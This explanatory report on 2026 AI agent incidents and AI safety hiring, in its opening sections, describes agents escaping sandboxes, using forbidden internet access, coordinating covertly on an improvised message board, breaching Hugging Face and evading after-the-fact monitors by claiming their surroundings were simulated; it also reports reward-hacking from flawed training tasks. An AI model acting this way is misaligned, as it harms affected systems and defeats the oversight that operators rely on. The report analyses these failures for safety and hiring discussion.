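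OpenAI's case supports the engineering explanation less. The company had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Engineers can't fix a flaw they don't know exists, but they can design on the assumption that there is one. OpenAI drew this lesson in its technical report on the incident, and now wants several independent controls for each security goal, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent escape.

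Monitoring might have prevented the breaches. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring. Monitors can also miss incidents. One group of Anthropic's new monitors, which check transcripts after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that everything around it was simulated.

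On the other reading, the models' behaviour and management's decisions caused the breaches, and engineering could only limit the damage. The main evidence about management is the warnings at OpenAI, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the right evaluation and to the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a shared service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders closed the routes they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another route.

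This resembles the Therac-25 case, in which the manufacturer repaired one fault and returned the machine to use while another remained. It also shows that an alert achieves little on its own. The tool worked, and people read what it reported, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working out who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. A safety engineer would count these procedures as part of the design, though many programmers would call them management.

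Nobody outside OpenAI has thoroughly checked this part of the account. The METR and Redwood investigators focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information. METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes. According to The Decoder, these inquiries would also cover whether a developer's planned fixes address those causes, and they could take weeks or months.

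The evidence that the models' behaviour mattered has grown stronger since July. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue the task, and a willingness to cause harm to finish it.

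In a simulated test modelled on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The choice of model matters, but 30% is still far too high to leave the internet connection open. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

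One case involved no misconfiguration. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In a test like this, engineers can restrict where the model goes and monitor what it does, but they can't cut it off from the internet, so much more depends on how the model behaves.

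That behaviour, however, depends partly on engineering. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the company's commercial product. Training also matters, because a badly built training task may reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with this weakness. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than the original model and several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April to repair them, and had flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings from its automated checks.

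Bad training tasks don't fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's slanted reasoning, and the rate of such reasoning didn't rise over the training runs it examined. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is separate from that inquiry. For now, the explanation of the models' behaviour therefore comes mostly from Anthropic.

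Neither reading fits all the cases. Ordinary checks would very probably have prevented the Irregular breaches. At OpenAI, better engineering might not have kept every agent inside its sandbox, but monitoring and a firm rule about stopping could well have ended the episode before it reached Hugging Face. The UK institute's case depends most on the model itself.

More engineers might not have been enough. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The earliest of the incidents disclosed in July also date from April. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. Engineers tend to secure what someone has recognised as dangerous, and a test that used made-up companies looked harmless.

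### Safety cases, and who could write them

A safety case starts with one main claim, that the system is safe enough, then breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so that other people can challenge the argument. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s, following a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. They have to show that their platforms are safe enough, and can't just wait for an inspector to find something wrong.

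In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A requirement that applied only before release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the July attack, a prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The trouble also began in training, where the first message-board post dates from 12 May.

A safety case for such a run might have made three supporting claims (these are invented):

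- No agent can reach the internet without permission.
- If one does, the staff on duty will know within an hour.
- Those staff have the authority to stop the run, and will use it.

The evidence for the first claim might be a report from people who had tried hard to break out of the sandbox. For the others, it might be a drill in which someone sets off a false alarm and times the response. When staff saw an agent online in late May, this did not contradict any claim that someone had signed. If someone had signed the first claim, the sighting would have contradicted it, and a strict rule would have required the run to stop until somebody repaired the argument.

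Safety cases are harder to write for training because the model changes during the run. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one training run. A safety case that was sound early in a run could therefore be wrong later, so developers would need to keep measuring the behaviour it relies on.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company with a launch date could easily make the same assumption about its system, particularly if its own staff write the safety case and its own managers approve it.

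Most software engineers have no training in system safety. They may never have done a hazard analysis, which is routine in aviation but not at companies that build websites. Many do know how to respond to alerts and how to review an incident without looking for someone to blame, and both skills help. But they usually aim to keep a service running, and when it crashes, restoring it quickly is normally good work. A safety engineer would first ask what the agents had been doing when the service crashed, and would want a reason to believe they couldn't do it again before restarting the tests.

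## Which organisations hire software engineers for safety work?

Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs on its job board and tagged each with the main skills it called for. An analysis of these tags found that 43% of the jobs were tagged with research, 24.4% with policy, 20.7% with software engineering and 18.7% with information security. (Many jobs had two or three tags.) So employers in the field often want engineers, though less than half as often as they want researchers.

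Organisations often want engineering and research skills in the same person. Of the 758 engineering posts, 362 (48%) also had the research tag, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between the two professions. The real overlap is probably larger, because 80,000 Hours tags only the most important skills, and an engineer on a research team usually needs some research sense even if the post lacks the tag. But there is still some distinction between the professions. Information security was another common tag, on 231 of the engineering posts, so at least 165 engineering posts had neither the research tag nor the security tag.

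The analysis sorted a little under half of the posts by type of employer, mostly from organisations' names. It gives only the most common tags for non-profits and academia, so for these the table shows the lowest and highest possible numbers of engineering posts.

| Employer | Posts | Tagged software engineering | Tagged both engineering and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 253 (39.2%) | 111 |
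| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 71 (33%) | 45 |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 20 (11.7%) | 15 |
| Non-profits | 440 | 43 to 92 | 43 |
| Academia | 229 | 23 to 45 | 23 |
| Not sorted | 1,954 | 277 to 348 | 125 |

The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. More of their engineering posts had the security tag (129 of 253) than the research tag. At the UK institute, nearly two thirds of the engineering posts were also research posts. An engineer with a security background will therefore find more openings at the companies.

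More than a third of the engineering posts, shown in the last row, were at organisations that the analysis didn't categorise, including many small companies. An engineer who looks only at well-known organisations will therefore miss a large part of the market.

Very few leadership posts call for engineering. Of 349 posts with titles such as director, head or chief, about ten (2.9%) had the engineering tag. The research tag was also uncommon, at 8.6%, while more than half had the management tag. This count would miss a senior engineer who leads a technical team without such a title.

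### How far to trust the count

All of this comes from one job board, run by 80,000 Hours, which lists only jobs that it thinks can help to reduce the largest risks from AI. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the board's AI listings rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 a month in 2024, but adds that 80,000 Hours had also become better at finding jobs. The organisation may also be better at finding vacancies at non-profits than at companies and governments.

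The number of postings may also differ from the number of jobs, because an employer may advertise one job twice, hire several people from one advertisement, or fill jobs without advertising. The count ends before the breaches of summer 2026, so it excludes any hiring that followed them. It also doesn't measure how hard the jobs were to fill.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) avoids the curation by reading vacancies directly from employers' hiring systems. On 17 June 2026 it found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations. Only 6% were open to people starting their careers, meaning that the job title included a word such as "junior" or "intern", or the employer asked for no more than two years' experience. By contrast, 46% had an explicitly senior title.

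80,000 Hours found that most of its listings were for junior and mid-career people, which seems to contradict this, but it counts anyone with one to four years' experience as junior. Among the 11 roles in the snapshot that stated a minimum, the median was four years, so a recent graduate may not qualify for a "junior" post on the job board. The snapshot doesn't separate engineers from other staff, and its sample is small.

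### Research and production at AI companies

In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the large AI companies have two kinds of technical safety job. People in research roles look for new safety methods and test them, while those in production roles add the successful ones to the systems customers use.

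In a researcher's experiment, a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, which looks like a good result (the figures in this example are invented). The company's product handles ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The filter stops 950 of those, but it also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests, or more than 100 for each dangerous one it stops. An engineer on the production side has to reduce the number of harmless requests blocked without letting more dangerous ones through. The filter also mustn't slow down every answer or break when traffic doubles.

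The same problem arises when a company changes the model itself. According to MATS Research, a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Outsiders can't study this work because it depends on the company's own systems.

MATS Research found that companies fill production roles largely from inside because the work needs senior engineering skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry, and existing staff already know the company's code and its standards for changing it. Newcomers from a fellowship, a mentored training programme lasting some months, rarely have either advantage. They have a better chance of getting a research role, especially if they specialise in an area such as evaluations.

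Anthropic's advertisements mostly support the distinction between the two kinds of job. Anthropic planned one of its research teams, Safeguards Labs, to have roughly three researchers for each software engineer, according to *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, a June 2026 advertisement. For another research post, it asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience with AI research projects. The person hired will write scripts that generate test questions for models, run experiments and contribute to papers. An engineer could probably do much, but not all, of this work from the first day.

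In July 2026 Anthropic advertised two production jobs in safety that were open to outsiders, neither of them for beginners. *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards ML Infrastructure* (2026) describes a job on a team that designs, builds and runs production infrastructure. The other job, a senior Safeguards post, offered $320,000 to $485,000 a year, according to a copy of the advertisement on an investor's job board.

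These advertisements don't refute MATS Research, since a company can advertise a job and then give it to someone it already employs. But MATS Research summarises impressions from 23 interviews, only some of them with people at AI companies, and doesn't count hires. It also has an interest in the subject, because it wants employers to hire the people it trains. Companies probably prefer their own engineers for this work and also hire experienced outsiders.

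Some engineers move into safety work without applying for it. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Because these engineers already worked there, job boards would not have recorded the change.

### Government institutes

The job-board analysis found 91 engineering posts at public bodies, 71 of them at the London-based UK AI Security Institute.

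The institute has been adding engineers to its research teams as well as to the central group that maintains Inspect. In October 2026 its team on chemical and biological risks was recruiting for "a dedicated engineering function", according to the AI Security Institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*. The team studies how far AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and whether the technical safeguards against such misuse work. Its staff include virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists. The engineers are responsible for the shared platform that the team's projects run on, so that each project doesn't have to build its own.

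The institute wants someone who has written a lot of production code in Python, can run large jobs on cloud computers and knows the usual tools for working with language models. Familiarity with computational biology is an advantage but not required. Applicants don't need to be researchers, but they should be able to turn a vague research request into an engineering plan.

Security rules exclude more people than the technical requirements do. Only UK nationals can apply for the chemical and biological post, and they must obtain security clearance, which normally requires five years' UK residence. They must also work in the London office at least three days a week. The institute's central engineering group, Core Technology, has looked for people at every level from junior to staff engineer. Besides working on Inspect, its teams run evaluations at scale and host openly available models for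 experiments.

Most offers at the UK AI Security Institute are between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance on top of the base salary. At the highest level, the allowance is nearly half of the total, and the post is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for technical staff. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance, into a pension.

### Non-profits, universities and security firms

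METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, whose staff helped to investigate the July attack, needs ordinary infrastructure skills. METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run the cloud systems behind its evaluations, which have many thousands of containers running at once. It required at least eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure and listed familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" as nice to have. The engineer also does some of the office's IT work, such as setting up accounts for new staff. The salary range was $285,548 to $428,581, which overlaps with what Anthropic offered for its senior Safeguards post.

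METR's research hiring has also moved towards engineering. In June 2026 METR was recruiting mainly for a team that improves its evaluations and runs them on the latest models. It wanted software engineering and the ability to carry out research much more than research science. It was also merging the applications for its research posts, so people who had applied for an engineer's or scientist's job didn't have to apply again. This suggests that METR doesn't see the two as separate professions.

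In August METR was seeking a platform engineer to protect its evaluation systems. It expected growing pressure from outsiders seeking the confidential information it holds about AI companies, and from AI agents running on its own machines. The engineer would find and fix weaknesses in the code, control what people and agents could access, and design safer sandboxes. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that may include a coding test, a take-home task and a paid trial of about two days in the office.

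Universities and similar institutions hire fewer engineers. Research was the most common skill in the academic postings, listed in 85.6% of them. The Alan Turing Institute is not a university, but its jobs are a fair guide to academic pay in Britain. In June 2026 it offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a post combining AI with offensive security, part of a government initiative that brings together universities, companies and officials to study the security of AI. The top of that range is well below the lowest salary band at the UK AI Security Institute, which is in the same city.

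Security start-ups are the hardest employers to count because the job-board analysis has no category for them. AI companies buy practice networks and attack scenarios from these firms, and building them is entirely engineering work. An engineer's work at one start-up, including any mistakes, may affect tests at several AI companies at once. Irregular, one of these start-ups, built the faulty test environments behind several of the 2026 breaches.

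### Audits and standards

Few employers seem to look for an engineer who is also a policy specialist. That combination isn't among the eight most common listed in the job-board analysis. More often, engineers produce evidence and other people use it to make policy. At the UK institute, for example, officials and AI developers use the results of tests that engineers helped build. METR has contributed to standards for running and reporting evaluations.

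Some of METR's work now resembles an audit. In August 2026 METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, a job connected with its new practice of placing staff inside AI companies. These staff investigate incidents, try to defeat the systems that monitor the companies' agents, and assess the risk of losing control of models used internally. Someone who can reconstruct an attack from computer logs would be useful there, even without knowing about regulation.

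An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company that fails to have the audit done risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

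The auditor must demonstrate competence, including experience of employing or contracting technical experts in the safety of such models. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. It suggests that firms that have audited cybersecurity could learn what they lack over time. Many security engineers would be familiar with that kind of audit.

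The law may require fewer engineers than its wording suggests. The auditor checks whether a company has followed the Act and its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, emphasises that the auditor doesn't have to test what a model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough. If the company has promised in its framework to protect an unreleased model from theft, an engineer might examine the access controls and logs. Much of the rest of the audit is interviews and document review, which a lawyer or an accountant can do.

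The audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, so it is too early to measure the law's effect on hiring. As a rough guess, if ten companies had to comply and each audit needed five full-time engineers all year, that would make 50 jobs, compared with the roughly 250 engineering posts a year listed on the job board.

California's two laws of September 2026 create less immediate demand. One sets up a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems and must have suitable expertise. It takes effect in January 2027, but it is voluntary (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The other requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), licensed accountants and their firms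 can be exempt from some of the rules, so legislators apparently expect accountants to do part of the work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards more audits being required or expected.

The laws could create engineering work sooner inside AI companies. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. It must also give the state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of models. To do either reliably, a company needs records of what its models have done and people who can search those records. Anthropic took months to find some of its own incidents in 2026, so even a company with many engineers may have to build some of this capacity from scratch.

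## Are engineers what safety teams lack most?

The number of jobs employers advertise is a poor guide to which staff they lack. Suppose an organisation advertises ten engineering posts and one chief of staff post. It fills all the engineering posts within a month but is still looking for a chief of staff a year later. Most of its adverts were for engineers, but its shortage is of chiefs of staff. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* warns that its own figures have this weakness, and that employers never advertise many of their senior posts.

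"Talent" is also too broad a word to be much use. 80,000 Hours began promoting the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015, then admitted in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) that it had helped to confuse people. A field lacks particular skills, so the most useful evidence comes from asking people who hire which skills they can't find.

### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at the training programme MATS held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. (This is Carson Jones, not the Andy Jones who wrote the 2021 essay.) They sorted people in the field into three types:

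- **Connectors** start new directions of research. They choose experiments on the basis of their own theory of how AI works and what could go wrong. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI's safety team, is an example.
- **Iterators** advance existing research by running many experiments quickly and learning from each one. The main example is the researcher Ethan Perez.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers, but are at their best managing people and projects.

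The interviewees' needs depended on where they worked.

| Employer or setting | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The company teams had a large backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators to clear it. Andy Jones had described a similar need three years earlier. Nearly every job on these teams also required very strong programming skills, because many developers would be lost in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

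Most small groups had formed around one founder's idea, so they had little use for a second person with big ideas. As groups approached 20 staff, they badly needed someone to manage people and projects.

A software engineer doesn't exactly match any of the three types. The closest is the iterator, and yams and colleagues found that iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as fast, productive engineers. But an iterator also has to decide which experiments to run next. Given a list of 40, an experienced iterator might notice after the sixth that the other 34 are no longer worth running, while someone who is only a fast engineer might run them all. Iterators hired from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training. An engineer who has led a team might do better as an amplifier, since organisations often hired amplifiers who had little previous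 contact with AI safety.

So in 2024 many employers wanted people with most of a good engineer's skills and some of a researcher's. That supports part of Andy Jones's claim, although the ranking lists engineers as a separate category only once, in second place. The interviews were anonymous and MATS published its own summary, so outsiders can't tell how large any of these gaps was.

### The shortage of senior people

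In September 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reported whom 38 people running organisations that work on AI safety found hardest to hire. They named good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, but not software engineers.

This is the most direct evidence against Jones's claim, but it is limited. The published summary doesn't break down the answers by type of organisation or give the number of respondents who named each group. A policy institute in Brussels may need European citizens badly but employ no engineers. If many of the 38 ran such organisations, engineers could be missing from the list even if technical teams badly needed them.

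Technical teams were the main focus of the interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025. A major bottleneck for these teams was senior people who could supervise others. Suppose a team has four senior researchers, and each can supervise three newcomers well. The team can take 12. A thirteenth adds little, however able she is and however much money the team has, while a fifth senior researcher makes room for three more. Teams in this position hire only people who need very little supervision, and rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. (Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't get approval for the posts.)

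These interviews are more encouraging for experienced engineers than for beginners. The skills employers found lacking included navigating a large production codebase, quickly understanding infrastructure someone else built, and judging how long a piece of code needs to last. Engineers learn all of these in ordinary industry jobs. But MATS Research thought that research taste, which engineering experience doesn't supply, was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

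In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* listed research managers, executives, founders, communicators, mid-career professionals and support staff. Someone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even without much AI experience. Research managers don't have to be great researchers, but they are hard to find because most people drawn to the field would rather do research themselves. An engineer who has spent ten years leading teams could fit several of these descriptions, though safety organizations may want her mainly for skills other than programming.

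The January list isn't independent of the MATS interviews, because it came from a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, co-wrote the 2024 report and gave guidance on the later one. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* provides better support. It cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, and in both, organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs.

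Applicants found this hard to believe. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why a field short of people seemed to get hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials for every job. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that many of these applicants lack the field-specific skills and knowledge that a job needs, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff.

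Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants naturally picks the one who can deliver soonest, and that this isn't a sign of a shortage. During the pandemic, technology companies that were desperate for staff hired people who weren't a perfect fit and trained them. He also asked why more money isn't going into producing managers if they are the bottleneck.

The comparison with technology companies is only partly fair. As another commenter pointed out about Google, a very large employer can take more risks on each hire, whereas one bad hire in a group of eight may take up much of the founder's time. But the question about managers is a good one. Alex Parry, another commenter, suggested that organisations cause some of the shortage themselves by preferring candidates with a couple of years inside the movement to people who have held much more responsible jobs elsewhere. If he is right,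 some of the managers these organisations lack have already applied to them, but his evidence was conversations with mid-career people, who may be inclined to see it that way.

### The case for security skills

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews the public material on hiring from roughly the previous three years, as of late April. It concludes, as MATS does, that technical research has plenty of junior people and too few senior ones. This agreement adds little independent evidence because, as Zurek acknowledges, the review relies heavily on MATS and Kidd.

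The review also cites a 2023 survey in which respondents often named information security experts as a group the field particularly needed. Nearly half of the AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for security skills. Regulators need some of this expertise too, but very few programmes prepare people for security work in AI.

None of this proves a shortage. Job vacancies are limited evidence of one, and the survey is three years old. A lack of special training programmes would matter less if companies could hire experienced security engineers from banks or cloud providers. Zurek also questioned how long the need would last, given what Anthropic's Mythos model could already do in cybersecurity.

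The breaches that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, after the review, make the need much harder to dispute. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to hire for, since a company with many good programmers can fill some of the gap from its own staff, as Anthropic did.

### What one more engineer adds

A shortage matters to an individual engineer because it affects how much difference she makes by joining a team. Suppose a new engineer on a safety team produces work worth 40 units a week. She also takes up 5 hours of a mentor's time, each of which would otherwise have produced 3 units. Her net contribution is 40 − (5 × 3) = 25 units.

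If the next candidate would have contributed a net 21 units, she adds only 4 by taking the job. If the post would have stayed empty, she adds all 25. She rarely knows which is true. If *p* is the probability that the post would have stayed empty, her expected gain is 4(1 − *p*) + 25*p*, or 4 + 21*p*. This is 6.1 units with a 10% chance of an empty post and 14.5 with a 50% chance.

An engineer's net contribution depends as much on the value of her mentor's time as on her own output. If a team is so short of senior people that each hour of mentoring displaces 8 units of work, an engineer who produces 40 units but needs five hours of mentoring contributes 40 − (5 × 8) = 0. A more experienced engineer with the same output who needs only one hour contributes 32. This is why a team can have hundreds of able applicants and the money to hire, yet leave a position unfilled.

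The calculation leaves out what happens to the candidate she beats. If he gives up on AI safety, she still adds 4. But if he takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, and contributes 21 there, the field gains 25. So even an engineer who is easy to replace in one job may add a lot if other teams can't fill their jobs. When hundreds of people compete for a few posts, the candidate she beats is more likely to end up without a safety job.

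### Taking the job or giving the money

An engineer could also keep an ordinary job and donate part of her salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. Suppose she donates $60,000 a year and a safety post costs an organisation $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, so her donation covers a fifth of a post. If the organisation has a candidate who would contribute 21 units a week but can't afford to hire him, her money adds about 4.2 units a week.

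That is almost the same as the 4 units she would add by taking a safety job that would otherwise go to a nearly equal candidate, and far less than the 25 she would add in a post that nobody else could fill. The 25 is slightly too high, because an organisation with an empty post can spend the unused salary on something else. If the safety job pays as much as her current one, she can also take it and still donate.

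The figure of 4.2 units holds only if money is what the organisation lacks. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that very small groups were generally short of funds. That may change, because some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on these problems in the coming years, according to 80,000 Hours. In April 2026, a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027. Zurek expected the share sale to bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage. An extra $60,000 does very little for an organisation that already has the money but has no one to supervise a new employee.

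Some good projects will still go unfunded. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people make grants in AI safety, and that they pass over promising projects because they have no time to assess them. Probably well over half of the philanthropic money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some kinds of project. An engineer who knows such a project well, perhaps because she has used its software, can give it money without waiting for a grantmaker. Her donation is likely to do more there than at a well-known organisation with several large funders.

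In the discussion Nick started, Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several charities in the movement, argued that most people in the movement should be earning to give because there are too few jobs. That is reasonable advice for an engineer with common skills who would only narrowly beat the next candidate, provided she can find a project that needs the money, but it is bad advice for someone who can fill a post that has been open for a year.

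### Was Jones wrong?

Soon after Andy Jones published *AI safety needs great engineers*, a reader asked how there could be a shortage when most people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that engineers didn't know they were wanted, that many lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic was "looking for very, very good software engineers".

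These answers make his claim much narrower than the essay's title. He was describing a shortage of excellent engineers with particular experience who cared about AI safety and knew about the jobs. The later evidence doesn't show that he was wrong about this at Anthropic in 2021, and the 2024 interviews suggest that company safety teams still set a very high standard for programming. His claim that engineers were scarcer than anyone else in the field as a whole was never well supported. The 2024 interviews suggested that the scarcest people were those who could also choose experiments, and by late 2025 the main shortage seemed to be of people who could supervise others.

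Part of the claim is out of date, because lack of awareness can't explain much when jobs attract hundreds of applicants. In 2021 Jones told engineers who could pass his test about machine learning libraries that major safety labs wanted to interview them. An engineer who passes it today, but has never worked on AI safety and would need close supervision, has no good reason to expect her skills alone to get her an interview. BlueDot Impact still tells graduates of its technical course that "AI safety needs excellent software engineers", which is probably true but easy for a junior engineer to misread.

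Safety teams are still short of senior engineers, even if this isn't their greatest shortage. They want people who can work in a large codebase without much help, especially if those people can also direct the work of others. Outsiders with that experience often know little about AI safety, and many people who know the field well are junior. Zurek found this trade-off in most kinds of safety job, and Jones meant something similar by a lack of "aligned engineering talent". However, surveys and interviews since 2025 point more consistently to a shortage of managers and research leads than of senior engineers.

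The claim is currently most plausible for security engineers, because they are clearly needed and few people have both security experience and knowledge of AI systems. It would be stronger with figures on how long security posts stay open compared with other posts, and how often candidates turn down offers.

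## How do engineers who try to move into AI safety fare?

Nobody knows what share of the software engineers who try to move into AI safety succeed. Employers publish very little, and although training programmes publish figures about the people they admit, none of the outcome figures from MATS, BlueDot Impact or ARENA, a five-week course in London, separates former software engineers from students and academics. The available evidence consists of partial figures about each route into the field and accounts by people who tried to enter it.

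### Applying for a job, or moving inside a company

The simplest route is to apply for an advertised job, which an engineer can do without leaving her current one. Safety employers rarely publish how many applicants they reject at each stage. The closest example comes from a charity in a related field, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). When CEA advertised for a full-stack engineer, 85 people applied, 48 passed the first sift, and the screening interview eliminated only three of those. Some withdrew, 35 did a trial task, and eight passed it. Doing well in the interview therefore gave an applicant no strong reason to expect the job.

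In interviews in 2026, 18 professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience described trying to move into AI safety. Not all were engineers, and their backgrounds ranged from technology to law and healthcare. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Seven came to feel they couldn't keep investing in the move. Three had won transition grants or places on paid fellowships. The interviewers also spoke to people who hire for safety organisations. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage.

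These interviews can't provide a success rate. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article about how the field recruits, so people with a bad experience may be over-represented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking.

An engineer who already works at an AI company may be able to avoid this competition by transferring to safety work, as some of Anthropic's product engineers did in 2026. She keeps her salary and already knows the code. But AI companies don't seem to publish how many people ask to transfer or how many succeed. An engineer who works elsewhere must first get an ordinary job at an AI company, and a safety role may never open up.

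### Getting into a fellowship

Researchers usually enter the field through fellowships. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which cites Zurek's own then-unpublished research. Zurek also expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026.

MATS, one of the best known, is a little less selective than that. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's records, counts 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and 126 offers, or 5.7%. The fellowship ran from June to August, so most engineers would have had to leave their job or negotiate three months' leave. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours spent on one application, though most applicants probably spent less.

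Being a good programmer helps less than an engineer might expect. For its largest track, which covers experimental research, MATS had a language model grade each applicant on five qualities and combined the grades into one score. MATS used that score to fill most of the places in the final stage, where mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would have best predicted the mentors' choices among 480 finalists.

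| Quality | Weight in MATS's score | Weight that best predicted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

In MATS's own score, an extra point for research counted nearly five times as much as one for software engineering. MATS also cut the research grade by up to 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics. The right-hand column is only a rough guide, because mentors ranked 65 of the 480 and the new weights predicted their choices only slightly better than the old ones. The zero for machine learning engineering may simply mean that this grade overlapped with the others.

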